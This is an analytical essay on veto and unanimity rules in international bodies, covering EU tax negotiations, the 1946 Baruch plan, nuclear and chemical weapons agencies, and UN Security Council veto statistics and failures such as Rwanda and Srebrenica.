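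The other governments had already obtained changes. *ECOFIN* (Gaveas, 2026) reported that Estonia accepted the text after the Irish presidency froze the minimum rates until the next revision, and that Greece got a transition period until 2036. Sweden wanted low taxes on nicotine pouches, while Finland complained that Ireland had given up all ambition on them. According to the trade site Vaping Post, governments settled this by agreeing to a minimum tax on pouches and leaving the amount for later. Ministers planned to try again on 11 December. Even if Malta gives way, the unanimity requirement will have weakened the law considerably.

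### How the minimum corporate tax passed

In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including Poland and Hungary, agreed on a minimum tax for large multinationals in talks led by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If a group with annual revenue of at least €750 million pays less than 15% on its profits in some country, another country, usually the one where the parent company is based, can collect the difference. The low-tax country can collect it first. The Commission proposed a directive in December 2021 so that all member states would apply the rules in the same way.

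By April 2022 Poland was the only government blocking the directive. The OECD agreement had a second part, which would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies make from customers in those countries. Poland wanted a binding guarantee that the minimum tax would not start before this second part did. This was a real concern, because the second part was further from completion and has still not taken effect. But Poland was also waiting for the Commission to approve its plan for about €35 billion in EU recovery money, which a dispute over its courts had delayed. The Commission approved the plan on 1 June, and Poland lifted its veto that month. The timing suggests that the two were connected, which Poland denied.

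Finance ministers expected to adopt the directive on 17 June, but Hungary, which had supported the text in the spring, refused. Its finance minister, Mihály Varga, said that a new tax would harm companies already suffering from the war and inflation. Hungary had an obvious interest in the subject because it taxed profits at 9%, the lowest rate in the EU, but it had accepted the 15% minimum only eight months earlier. Like Poland, it was also waiting for EU money. Tax Journal's *EU watch* called the two countries' reasons "often dubious".

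Other governments looked for ways to put pressure on Hungary. In July the United States announced that it would end its tax treaty with Hungary. In September France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain said they would introduce the minimum tax under national law if necessary. A national tax could still apply to profits made in Hungary, because a country where a parent company is based may top up the tax on its subsidiaries elsewhere.

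On 12 December EU ambassadors agreed on a package that linked the tax to the €18 billion loan for Ukraine and the money withheld from Hungary. An EU diplomat described it to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ as a straightforward exchange of vetoes for money. The Council of the EU's official reason for reducing the amount withheld was that Hungary had carried out some of its promised anti-corruption reforms.

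Hungary obtained a smaller freeze on its regional funds and approval of its plan for €5.8 billion in recovery money. The governments froze €6.3 billion, or 55% of the funds concerned, instead of the €7.5 billion, or 65%, that the Commission had recommended. Without approval of the plan by the end of the year, Hungary would have permanently lost 70% of the recovery money, about €4 billion, according to *Hungary closer to obtaining recovery funds* (2022), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Even with approval, Hungary would receive the money only after meeting further conditions.

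The other governments got the directive and kept most of the freeze. They could also finance the loan through the EU budget, which was simpler than giving national guarantees. Ukraine got predictable funding for 2023. Hungary had little leverage left over the loan because the others had agreed on a way around its veto the week before, as bne IntelliNews' *EU ambassadors reach megadeal on global minimum tax* reported.

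The two sides could make this trade because different voting rules applied to what each wanted. Hungary could veto the tax and the budget change for the loan. Decisions on Hungary's money needed only a qualified majority, and the deadline for the recovery plan worked against Hungary. If Hungary had also been able to veto the freeze, the other member states would have had much less to bargain with.

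Poland then held up the whole package for several days. The Council adopted it on 15 December after Poland dropped its reservation, according to Agence Europe. Hungary, which had opposed the tax, abstained on it, according to PwC's *EU Member States give final approval to proposed Pillar Two Directive*. Companies below the €750 million threshold could still pay Hungary's 9% rate.

Most member states applied the minimum tax from 2024. In January 2026, under American pressure, the countries in the OECD talks agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the rules that let one country top up tax on profits earned in another. Each country can still top up the tax on profits these groups earn within its borders.

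### Why willing governments failed to agree on a financial transaction tax

The Commission proposed the financial transaction tax in 2011, soon after governments had spent large sums rescuing banks. It would have charged at least 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. Britain feared the tax would harm London's financial industry. Sweden had taxed share trades in the 1980s, and much of the trading had moved to London.

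When it became clear in 2012 that the 27 member states would not agree on a financial transaction tax, eleven governments asked to go ahead through enhanced cooperation: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission made them a new proposal with the same rates in February 2013. Estonia left the group in March 2016, and the other ten never agreed. *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*, by Baert for the European Parliament's research service, records that the Commission saw little prospect of an agreement in June 2023 and announced in October 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

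The ten countries wanted different taxes. France wanted to protect its large derivatives business, so it preferred a narrow tax like the one it already charged on shares. Others wanted to include derivatives, because traders could use them to avoid a tax on shares. Belgium worried about the cost to pension funds. Countries with small financial markets feared they would collect too little to cover the expense of running the tax, and wanted a share of the money raised elsewhere. By 2019 Germany was proposing to tax only purchases of shares in large companies, which would have raised about €3.5 billion a year. Austria rejected the proposal in early 2020, saying it would hit small investors and leave speculators alone.

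Even with enhanced cooperation, London and Luxembourg stayed outside the tax, and the participating states disagreed about how far they could tax trades there without driving business away. Their national taxes also made agreement less urgent. France, Italy and Spain each introduced one, and at least seven member states now tax financial transactions in some form, according to RegFollower, a tax news site.

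The veto still contributed to the failure. Enhanced cooperation excludes the votes of states that stay out, but the participants needed unanimity among themselves because the subject was tax. The treaty let them switch to qualified majority voting if they all agreed, but they never made the switch. With the 95% chance of acceptance assumed earlier, ten veto holders would all agree about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for 27. Under majority voting, Germany, France and a few others might have passed the narrow tax on shares against Austria's opposition, though it would have been much smaller than the tax the Commission proposed in 2011. The veto can explain why the ten adopted nothing, but the Commission's larger tax had also lost the support of important participants.

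### The Commission's plan of 2019

In January 2019 the European Commission's *Towards a more efficient and democratic decision making in EU tax policy* (2019) proposed to replace unanimity in four steps:

1. Measures against tax fraud and evasion, and common reporting rules for businesses, which do not directly change what governments can tax.
2. Taxes that support other goals, such as climate policy and public health.
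3. Taxes that the EU has already largely harmonised, mainly value added tax and excise duties.
4. Other major projects, such as the common corporate tax base and the taxation of digital companies.

Governments only have to consult the European Parliament on tax, but it would decide jointly with them. The Commission asked EU leaders to act quickly on the first two steps and to consider the others by the end of 2025. It argued that governments negotiate less seriously when they can veto the result, and that they use tax proposals to win concessions on unrelated matters. For example, some had held up a 2016 directive against tax avoidance to get permission for a special method of collecting value added tax.

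The Commission began with the least disputed subjects to make the plan easier to accept. But it published all four steps together, so a government worried about the fourth step had a reason to refuse the first. When finance ministers discussed the plan that February, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden were among its opponents. EU leaders could not use the passerelle clause without the consent of these governments, and the plan offered the governments nothing in exchange for giving up their vetoes.

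EU leaders never took the first step. In October 2025, shortly before its own deadline for the last two steps, the Commission announced that it would withdraw four tax proposals that had failed to win unanimous support, including the financial transaction tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EU wants to withdraw four tax bills due to lack of consensus*. The others concerned shell companies, the pricing of trade between companies in the same group, and tax rules that favour debt. *Tax at the heart of EU policymaking*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes this as a more selective approach to tax legislation.

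### What unanimity costs and what it protects

The Commission supported its plan with estimates of what the EU was losing because governments had not acted:

| Subject | Commission's estimate | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncollected value added tax | €147 billion a year | It includes insolvencies and mistakes as well as fraud, and no reform could recover all of it |
| Fraud involving value added tax | About €50 billion a year | Fraudsters hide their sales, so the amount is an inference |
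| Common corporate tax base | Up to 1.2% more growth, about €180 billion | An economic model of the long run; the sum is extra output, not tax revenue |
| Financial transaction tax | €57 billion a year | How much trading would stop or move abroad; it also counted London |
| Digital services tax | About €5 billion a year | Companies' taxable sales; it leaves out the cost of any American retaliation |

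The figures for the transaction tax and the corporate tax base are the most open to dispute. Sweden's experience showed how easily trading can move, and Britain has since left the EU. The effect of a common tax base depends on how governments change their own rates in response. The digital tax estimate is more reliable, because a 3% charge on sales is simple to calculate. But the Commission also claimed that digital companies paid an effective rate of 9.5% while traditional ones paid 23.2%. These rates came from calculations for hypothetical investments, including tax breaks for research, and did not measure what companies had paid.

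No estimate can be counted entirely as a cost of unanimity, because a qualified majority might also have rejected these proposals or weakened them, as the ten participants did with the transaction tax.

Supporters of the veto argue that it protects democracy, because voters elect national governments partly to decide how much tax to collect and from whom. If a majority of other countries could overrule those governments, an Irish voter who disliked a tax could not remove the ministers responsible. In 2019 the Commission replied that the European Parliament would have a vote, and that fears of interference with corporate tax rates were "unjustified". Less than three years later it proposed the 15% minimum. This limits how low governments can set their rates, although it does not harmonise them and followed an agreement that all the governments concerned had joined. Governments therefore had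 some reason to distrust the Commission's assurance.

The economic argument is that tax competition restrains governments. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that governments will tax too much unless people and businesses can move elsewhere, and that an agreement among governments to stop competing works like a cartel. Small countries on the edge of Europe also argue that low taxes help them attract companies that would otherwise prefer a larger market.

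Average corporate tax rates in the EU fell from about 35% in the mid-1990s to a little over 20% by the early 2020s, as the theory of tax competition predicts. But corporate tax revenue did not fall as a share of the economy, partly because governments removed exemptions and more businesses incorporated. These are averages, and countries differ widely. Profits reported in Ireland, for example, may have left another country with less to tax. The Commission argued that governments make up for such losses by taxing wages and consumption more heavily, because workers and shoppers move less easily than capital.

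Both arguments are much stronger for tax rates than for secrecy. A country that sets a low rate is deciding how to tax activity on its own territory, even if others lose by it. When Luxembourg's banks concealed interest from the German authorities, Luxembourg was helping German residents break a law that German voters had chosen. The unanimity rule protected Luxembourg's control over its banks at the expense of Germany's control over its taxes. The first step of the 2019 plan covered this kind of case and would have left governments free to set their own rates.

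## The veto in agencies that control nuclear and chemical weapons

In June 1946, less than a year after the US Senate accepted the UN Charter and its veto, the United States proposed removing the veto for atomic energy alone. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed. Members of the agencies that now control nuclear and chemical weapons can decide by majority vote that a state has broken the rules. But only the Security Council, where the veto still applies, can order all countries to act against that state.

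### The American plan of 1946

In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, prepared its position through a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Most of the ideas came from the committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. Their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

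Nuclear power and nuclear bombs require much the same materials and plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) ruled out "any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" if governments ran these plants themselves. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Governments could run power stations and other safe facilities under licence. This would make cheating easier to recognise, because a government with its own uranium enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it intended to do with the plant.

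The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that none gained a large advantage if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other governments time to respond, if necessary by going to war. They did not propose a way of deciding on that response, because they regarded punishment as a political question. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the consultants were also wrong to believe that the Authority could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could make bombs from it.

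President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the Commission. Baruch thought that a warning might come as little as three months before an attack and would not be enough. On 14 June 1946 he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no permanent member should be able to veto it. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties because they thought them unworkable. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also had doubts.

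Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up a protection, the veto, that the United States had demanded for itself a year earlier. He defended the exception by saying that it covered only atomic energy and that states would accept it freely by signing the treaty.

His plan would have prevented any government from vetoing the Authority's daily work, including inspections, and any permanent member from vetoing punishment in the Security Council. Governments have since accepted majority decisions on inspection, but never on punishment.

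Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. A committee would then study how to check that governments were obeying the treaty, and the Security Council would keep its veto. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

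### The votes on the plan

By late 1946 Baruch was pressing for a quick vote. According to Time's *Atomic Age*, most of the Commission opposed the rush, and Baruch made his first concession after months of refusing. Even friendly delegates disliked his position on the veto. Canada's representative, General McNaughton, argued that military sanctions against a great power would mean war, whether it resisted by force or by veto. Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written soon after the talks collapsed, reports that Britain's representative, Alexander Cadogan, had hoped different wording might win everyone's agreement.

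On 30 December the Commission adopted its first report, which included the ban on vetoing punishment, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe say this vote took place in the Security Council and call the abstentions an effective veto, but it took place in the Commission, where no member had a veto. The Commission could only make recommendations, which the Soviet Union could block in the Council.

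The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. That September, ten of the Commission's members approved a second report, the Soviet Union voted against it, and Poland abstained. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the Commission's reports. The General Assembly then supported the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but it could not put the plan into effect. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

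### Whether the veto dispute sank the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. The Soviet bomb programme is the clearest cause. Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

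The two governments also disagreed about inspection. The United States wanted checks thorough enough to find a secret programme. Inspectors with that much access could have shown an enemy which Soviet plants to bomb, and Stalin's government feared letting foreigners move freely around the country in any case. In March 1947 Gromyko called international management of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious". That June he offered inspection instead, but inspectors would normally visit only plants that governments had declared, so they were unlikely to find a secret one.

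The United States and the Soviet Union also could not agree on who should give something up first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Americans never set a date for giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets in the first stage and then withdrawn without losing much. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

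Many American officials were reluctant to give up the bomb. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Many officials also expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) reports that Baruch came to believe that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan, which faced many other obstacles. Early in 1947 Gromyko accepted that the inspecting body could take some decisions by majority vote, and the talks still failed. Wu blames Baruch for not exploring this offer, but Baruch had already resigned. Shils makes a fairer criticism. He agrees that a concession might have changed nothing, but thinks the United States should have made one anyway, since it would have lost little and could have found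 out whether the Soviet Union would accept any effective control. The quarrel also took up the early months of the talks, when goodwill mattered most. As Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, the evidence behind these judgments is much better for American decisions than for Soviet ones.

Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the veto "strategically irrelevant". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued in 1946 that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by war. A majority vote in the Security Council would not have made war against a great power any less dangerous.

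This argument is weaker when the violator is a smaller state allied with a permanent member. Other governments could punish such a state without starting a war between great powers, but they would need as many countries as possible to join the sanctions, and a veto leaves each country free to refuse. Most of the later disputes over nuclear and chemical weapons have involved such states.

### An agency that can find violations but not punish them

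In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed the organisation that began work in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as a weaker version of the Authority planned in 1946. Governments keep their own uranium and nuclear plants, and the agency's inspectors check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Soviet Union had dismissed Eisenhower's idea as propaganda but joined the agency at its founding.

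The agency's board has 35 members with one vote each. It tries to reach consensus, but when it votes, a simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough for most decisions, and no state has a veto. The permanent members have long held seats because the board reserves places for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Under the agency's statute, a suspected violation goes through these steps:

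1. Inspectors report the problem to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the board.
2. If the board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
3. If the state does not correct it, the board can cut off the agency's help, ask for the return of materials and suspend the state's rights as a member.
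4. Anything stronger, such as sanctions that bind every country, needs a decision by the Security Council.

The permanent members had little to fear from majority voting on the board. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The board can find that Iran or North Korea has broken its promise not to build a bomb, but no permanent member has made that promise. The treaty also does not require the five to open their weapons programmes to inspectors, though they have voluntarily let the agency inspect some civilian sites.

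### North Korea from the first finding to sanctions

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. On 9 February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

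| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Apr 1993 | Agency's board | Find a violation and report it to the Security Council | 28–2–4 |
| 11 May 1993 | Security Council | Call on North Korea to comply, without sanctions | 13–0–2 |
| 10 Jun 1994 | Agency's board | Cut off most of the agency's technical help | 28–1–4 |
| 12 Feb 2003 | Agency's board | Report further violations to the Council | 31–0–2 |
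| 14 Oct 2006 | Security Council | Impose sanctions after the first nuclear test | 15–0–0 |
| 26 May 2022 | Security Council | Tighten sanctions after missile tests | 13–2–0, vetoed by Russia and China |

China voted against the finding in April 1993, but the board adopted it, seven weeks after the agency had asked for access. In the Council, China could have blocked any response, but it abstained in May because the resolution contained no sanctions. Nobody put sanctions to a vote that year, so the voting record contains no veto, although China's known opposition had limited what the sponsors could propose.

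In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its earlier plutonium production. The United States began to prepare sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. South Korea and Japan, which would have suffered most in a war, were nervous. Former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and arranged talks, which led that October to an agreement to freeze North Korea's plutonium plants in exchange for fuel and new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. Sanctions might not have achieved as much, so the Council's failure to act was not entirely a loss.

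The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and again announced that it was leaving the treaty. This time nobody on the board voted against reporting it to the Council. China voted in favour and Russia abstained, but in April 2003 China and Russia kept the Council from issuing even a formal statement of criticism. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb and more than 13 years after the board's first finding.

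The Council's unanimous sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The Council tightened them repeatedly until 2017, but North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests. The possibility of a veto helps to explain why the Council responded so late, but not why North Korea kept its weapons afterwards. Chinese trade did, however, make the sanctions easier to withstand.

Two other reports to the Council show how much depended on the permanent members. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran, and all five permanent members voted in favour. The Council imposed sanctions that December, after Russia secured an exemption for a reactor it was building in Iran. Snapback restored these sanctions, among others, in 2025. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that inspectors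 thought was very likely a secret reactor. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

### The vote to name users of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It applies the same ban to every member, so the United States and Russia had to declare and destroy their stockpiles. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, can investigate a permanent member under the same rules as any other member. When members can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, their full conference decides by a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

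After Russia's vetoes ended the Council's inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria in November 2017, no international body had the job of identifying who was responsible for new ones. Britain proposed giving that job to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Britain had its own reason to act, because it blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. At a special session in The Hague, members adopted the proposal on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 71 votes needed to pass.

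Russia argued that the Convention gave the agency only technical tasks, that assigning blame belonged to the Security Council, and that members would have to amend the treaty to change this. The objection had some basis, since inspectors had until then reported only on whether an attack had involved chemical weapons. But the Convention already required them to report any information that might help identify where the weapons came from, and it gave the conference broad authority to promote the treaty's aims. The kind of amendment Russia said was needed fails if a single member votes against it, so Russia was in effect asking for a procedure in which it would have a veto.

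In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a group to review the decision, and the conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. It then voted 99 to 27 for a budget that paid for the new investigators. A majority that creates an investigation must also be able to fund it, and here the same voting rule applied to both decisions.

The investigators published their first findings in April 2020. Their first four reports reached these conclusions:

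| Place | Date of attack | Chemical | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah (three attacks) | Mar 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib | Feb 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Douma | Apr 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Marea | Sep 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |

Russia and Syria rejected the findings against the Syrian government. They cited two former inspectors who disputed the agency's earlier work on Douma, where 43 people died. The agency replied that neither inspector had seen all the evidence. The investigators used a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Still, the report on Marea makes it harder to argue that the investigators looked only for evidence against Assad.

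### What followed the findings

In July 2020 the agency's 41-member executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities involved in the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the full conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the agency. The agency had never done this to a member before. In November 2023 the conference also recommended, by 69 votes to 10 with 45 abstentions, that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment.

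Assad's government could tolerate these penalties. It lost its vote in an organisation where it was usually outvoted, and most of the governments willing to restrict trade with it had already done so. Under the Convention, members can bring especially serious cases to the Security Council, but Russia could veto sanctions there, as it had in 2017. Syria began to cooperate much more fully only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

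The investigators could work from samples, witnesses, satellite images and flight records, most of which they could obtain without Assad's permission. Eighty-two governments could support that work with a vote and a small amount of money. But getting Syria to hand over its weapons would have required either its consent or pressure from states strong enough to overcome Russian protection, and no voting rule inside the agency could supply that pressure.

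Majorities have had even less power over Russia. The agency confirmed the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury, but left it to Britain to say who was responsible. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the executive council. This reduced Russia's influence over the agency's decisions but did not give the agency access to Russian laboratories.

The Convention does give its members a strong way to get access. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory, and the executive council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspection therefore goes ahead by default, and neither Russia nor the United States can veto it. In the Convention's first 25 years no government requested one, even after the Salisbury poisonings. A government that did so would risk being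 refused entry, finding nothing because the suspect had moved the evidence, or facing a retaliatory demand to inspect its own sites.

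## What the cases share and where they differ

By the end of November 2026 the five permanent members had cast at least 323 vetoes, which blocked about 265 proposals:

| Permanent member | Vetoes before 1990 | Vetoes since 1990 | Total | On UN membership applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
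| China | 3 | 20 | 23 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Most of these figures come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2026), which covers vetoes through 7 April 2026. The table adds the later vetoes by Russia and China on the Iran sanctions panel and by Russia on Western Sahara.

In the UN's first two decades the Soviet Union vetoed often, because Western states and their supporters had a majority in the General Assembly. The United States cast no veto until March 1970. By then decolonisation had changed the UN's membership, and the United States began to veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. According to Security Council Report, permanent members blocked only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade, but they blocked 37 between 2015 and 2024. China has cast 18 vetoes since 2007, all of them together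 with Russia.

The best record for the EU is a dataset that the political scientist Michal Ovádek has compiled from public reports since June 2011. *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* counts a veto whenever a government blocks a joint measure that needs unanimity, even temporarily. By March 2026 Ovádek had found 48, including 21 by Hungary and seven by Poland, according to Heinz (2026) in Euronews. A year earlier, Ovádek (2025) had counted 18 Hungarian vetoes, half of them from October 2023 or later. A study for the European Parliament found at least 30 vetoes on foreign policy alone between 2016 and 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

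### Why the counts mislead

The Soviet and Russian total is much larger than the American one partly because the Soviet Union blocked many countries from joining the UN. It vetoed Italy's application at least five times. Without vetoes of membership applications, the totals are 107 for the Soviet Union and Russia and 87 for the United States.

The total number of vetoes also depends on how many permanent members vote against the same draft, because each of their negative votes counts as a separate veto. Britain, France and the United States jointly blocked ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, which added 30 vetoes to the count.

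Even the UN's own list of vetoes is incomplete. The list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* has no entry for 13 December 1955, when the Republic of China vetoed Mongolia's application for UN membership and the Soviet Union blocked several others. It also omits some vetoed amendments, including two on Ukraine that Russia vetoed in February 2025.

Some sponsors force votes they expect to lose, as France admitted doing over Syria in July 2012. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, by Sievers and Daws, describes another case from February 2019, when members voted on two rival drafts on Venezuela that everyone expected to fail. A rising veto count can therefore mean that members disagree more or that they have become less willing to hide their disagreements.

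Other drafts get too few votes to pass, so no veto is needed. In 2018 permanent members vetoed three drafts, and four more failed for lack of votes, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*. In March 2026 the United States did not need to veto the Russian draft calling for a ceasefire with Iran because the draft got only four votes.

The largest gap in the counts is vetoes that were threatened or expected but never cast. A permanent member whose threat is believable usually doesn't have to carry it out. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorisation, because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. The list of vetoes therefore doesn't include this case. Security Council Report suggests that a research institute should keep a record of such threats. This would be difficult, because members rarely circulate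 a draft officially unless they expect it to pass, and diplomats often disagree about whether anyone made a threat.

Permanent members can also block candidates for Secretary-General, and most of these blocking votes stay out of the official record. The Council chooses its candidate in private, after informal polls. On 30 November 2026, two permanent members objected to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, until then the frontrunner, and one objected to Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026). None of these objections will appear in the veto list unless the Council holds a formal vote.

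The EU has no official list of vetoes. SWP's *EU Council Monitor*, a German database of voting records, can collect only public votes, and most EU decisions outside legislation are made without a public vote. Ovádek warns that a government can keep quiet when another is already blocking a measure. Other governments probably had unspoken objections to some of the measures Hungary blocked with its 21 vetoes, as the bargaining over sanctions in July 2026 suggested.

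### Rwanda and Srebrenica

The Council failed most badly in the 1990s, the decade with the fewest vetoed drafts. No member vetoed a draft on Rwanda in 1994. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there when the genocide began on 7 April. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers that day, and Belgium withdrew its troops, the best equipped in the force. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, offered the Council three options: a large reinforcement, a token presence or complete withdrawal. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the mission to about 270 people.

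The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops. By late July the mission had only about 550, and some 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, had been murdered.

Security Council Report names Rwanda among the conflicts in which the veto or the threat of it held the Council back. This is partly true. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in a battle in Somalia six months before the genocide and at first wanted all the peacekeepers to leave Rwanda, so other Council members had little reason to propose a rescue. But the veto cannot explain why so few governments sent troops after the Council asked for them. An independent inquiry for the UN in 1999 blamed a lack of resources and political will.

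In April 1993 the Council declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a "safe area", and later added five others. The Secretary-General advised that deterring attacks on them would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council authorised 7,600. Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica from a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers on 11 July 1995 and murdered about 8,000 men and boys over the following days.

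Before the Srebrenica massacre, the only veto on the Bosnian war was Russia's in December 1994, on a draft about trade with Serb-held areas. In June 1993 a draft to exempt the Bosnian government from the UN arms embargo got six votes in favour and none against. It failed because the other nine members, including Britain, France and Russia, abstained. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a draft that would have marked the massacre's twentieth anniversary by condemning it as genocide.

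Majority voting would probably not have saved either population, because the Council cannot order governments to provide soldiers, whatever its voting rule.

### What statistical studies have found

Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt's *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012) tests whether the UN's mission or the permanent members' interests better explain how far it became involved in international crises between 1945 and 2002. If the UN follows its mission, it should do more in crises that are violent or likely to spread. If it follows the permanent members' interests, their alliances and other ties should predict what it does. Severity and the danger of escalation predicted UN involvement better than the permanent members' ties did, but the UN often failed to act on its principles when a permanent member's own interests were directly at stake.

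This fits the cases on Ukraine and Gaza, and it also shows how unusual they are. A reader who looks only at vetoed drafts would underestimate how often the permanent members have let the Council act. However, measuring involvement can overstate the UN's effect. In Bosnia, the UN was heavily involved without doing much to end the crisis.

Other studies have measured what the elected members' votes are worth. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), compared the aid that countries received before, during and after their two years on the Council. While a country was a member, its American aid rose by 59% and its UN aid by 8%. The increase was larger in years with major diplomatic events, and it ended when the country left the Council. *Global Horse Trading*, by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland (2009), used data on 191 countries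 from 1951 to 2004 and found that elected members were also more likely to receive loans from the International Monetary Fund.

These studies cannot show that any country sold a particular vote. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise, and the United States has good reasons to want the elected members' support, which helps it pass its own drafts and defeat others without using its veto.

*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), by Heiner Schulz and Thomas König, examined how long the European Commission's legislative proposals took to become law. Proposals that needed only a qualified majority passed faster than those that needed unanimity. Involving the European Parliament slowed them down. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the voting rule, because governments have kept unanimity for the subjects on which they disagree most. Tax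 laws, for example, would take longer to pass than technical standards under any voting rule.

Forethought cites a survey in which people who work in international bodies rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. According to its overview of the research, though, unanimity improves compliance once members have agreed.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who blocked | Main motive | Default | Workaround | Result |
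|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria: sanctions and court referral | Russia, China | Ally | No UN penalties | Evidence body; trials in Europe | Assad's commanders out of reach |
| Syria: chemical weapons inquiry | Russia | Ally | Inquiry ends | Majority vote in the weapons agency | Syria named but not disarmed |
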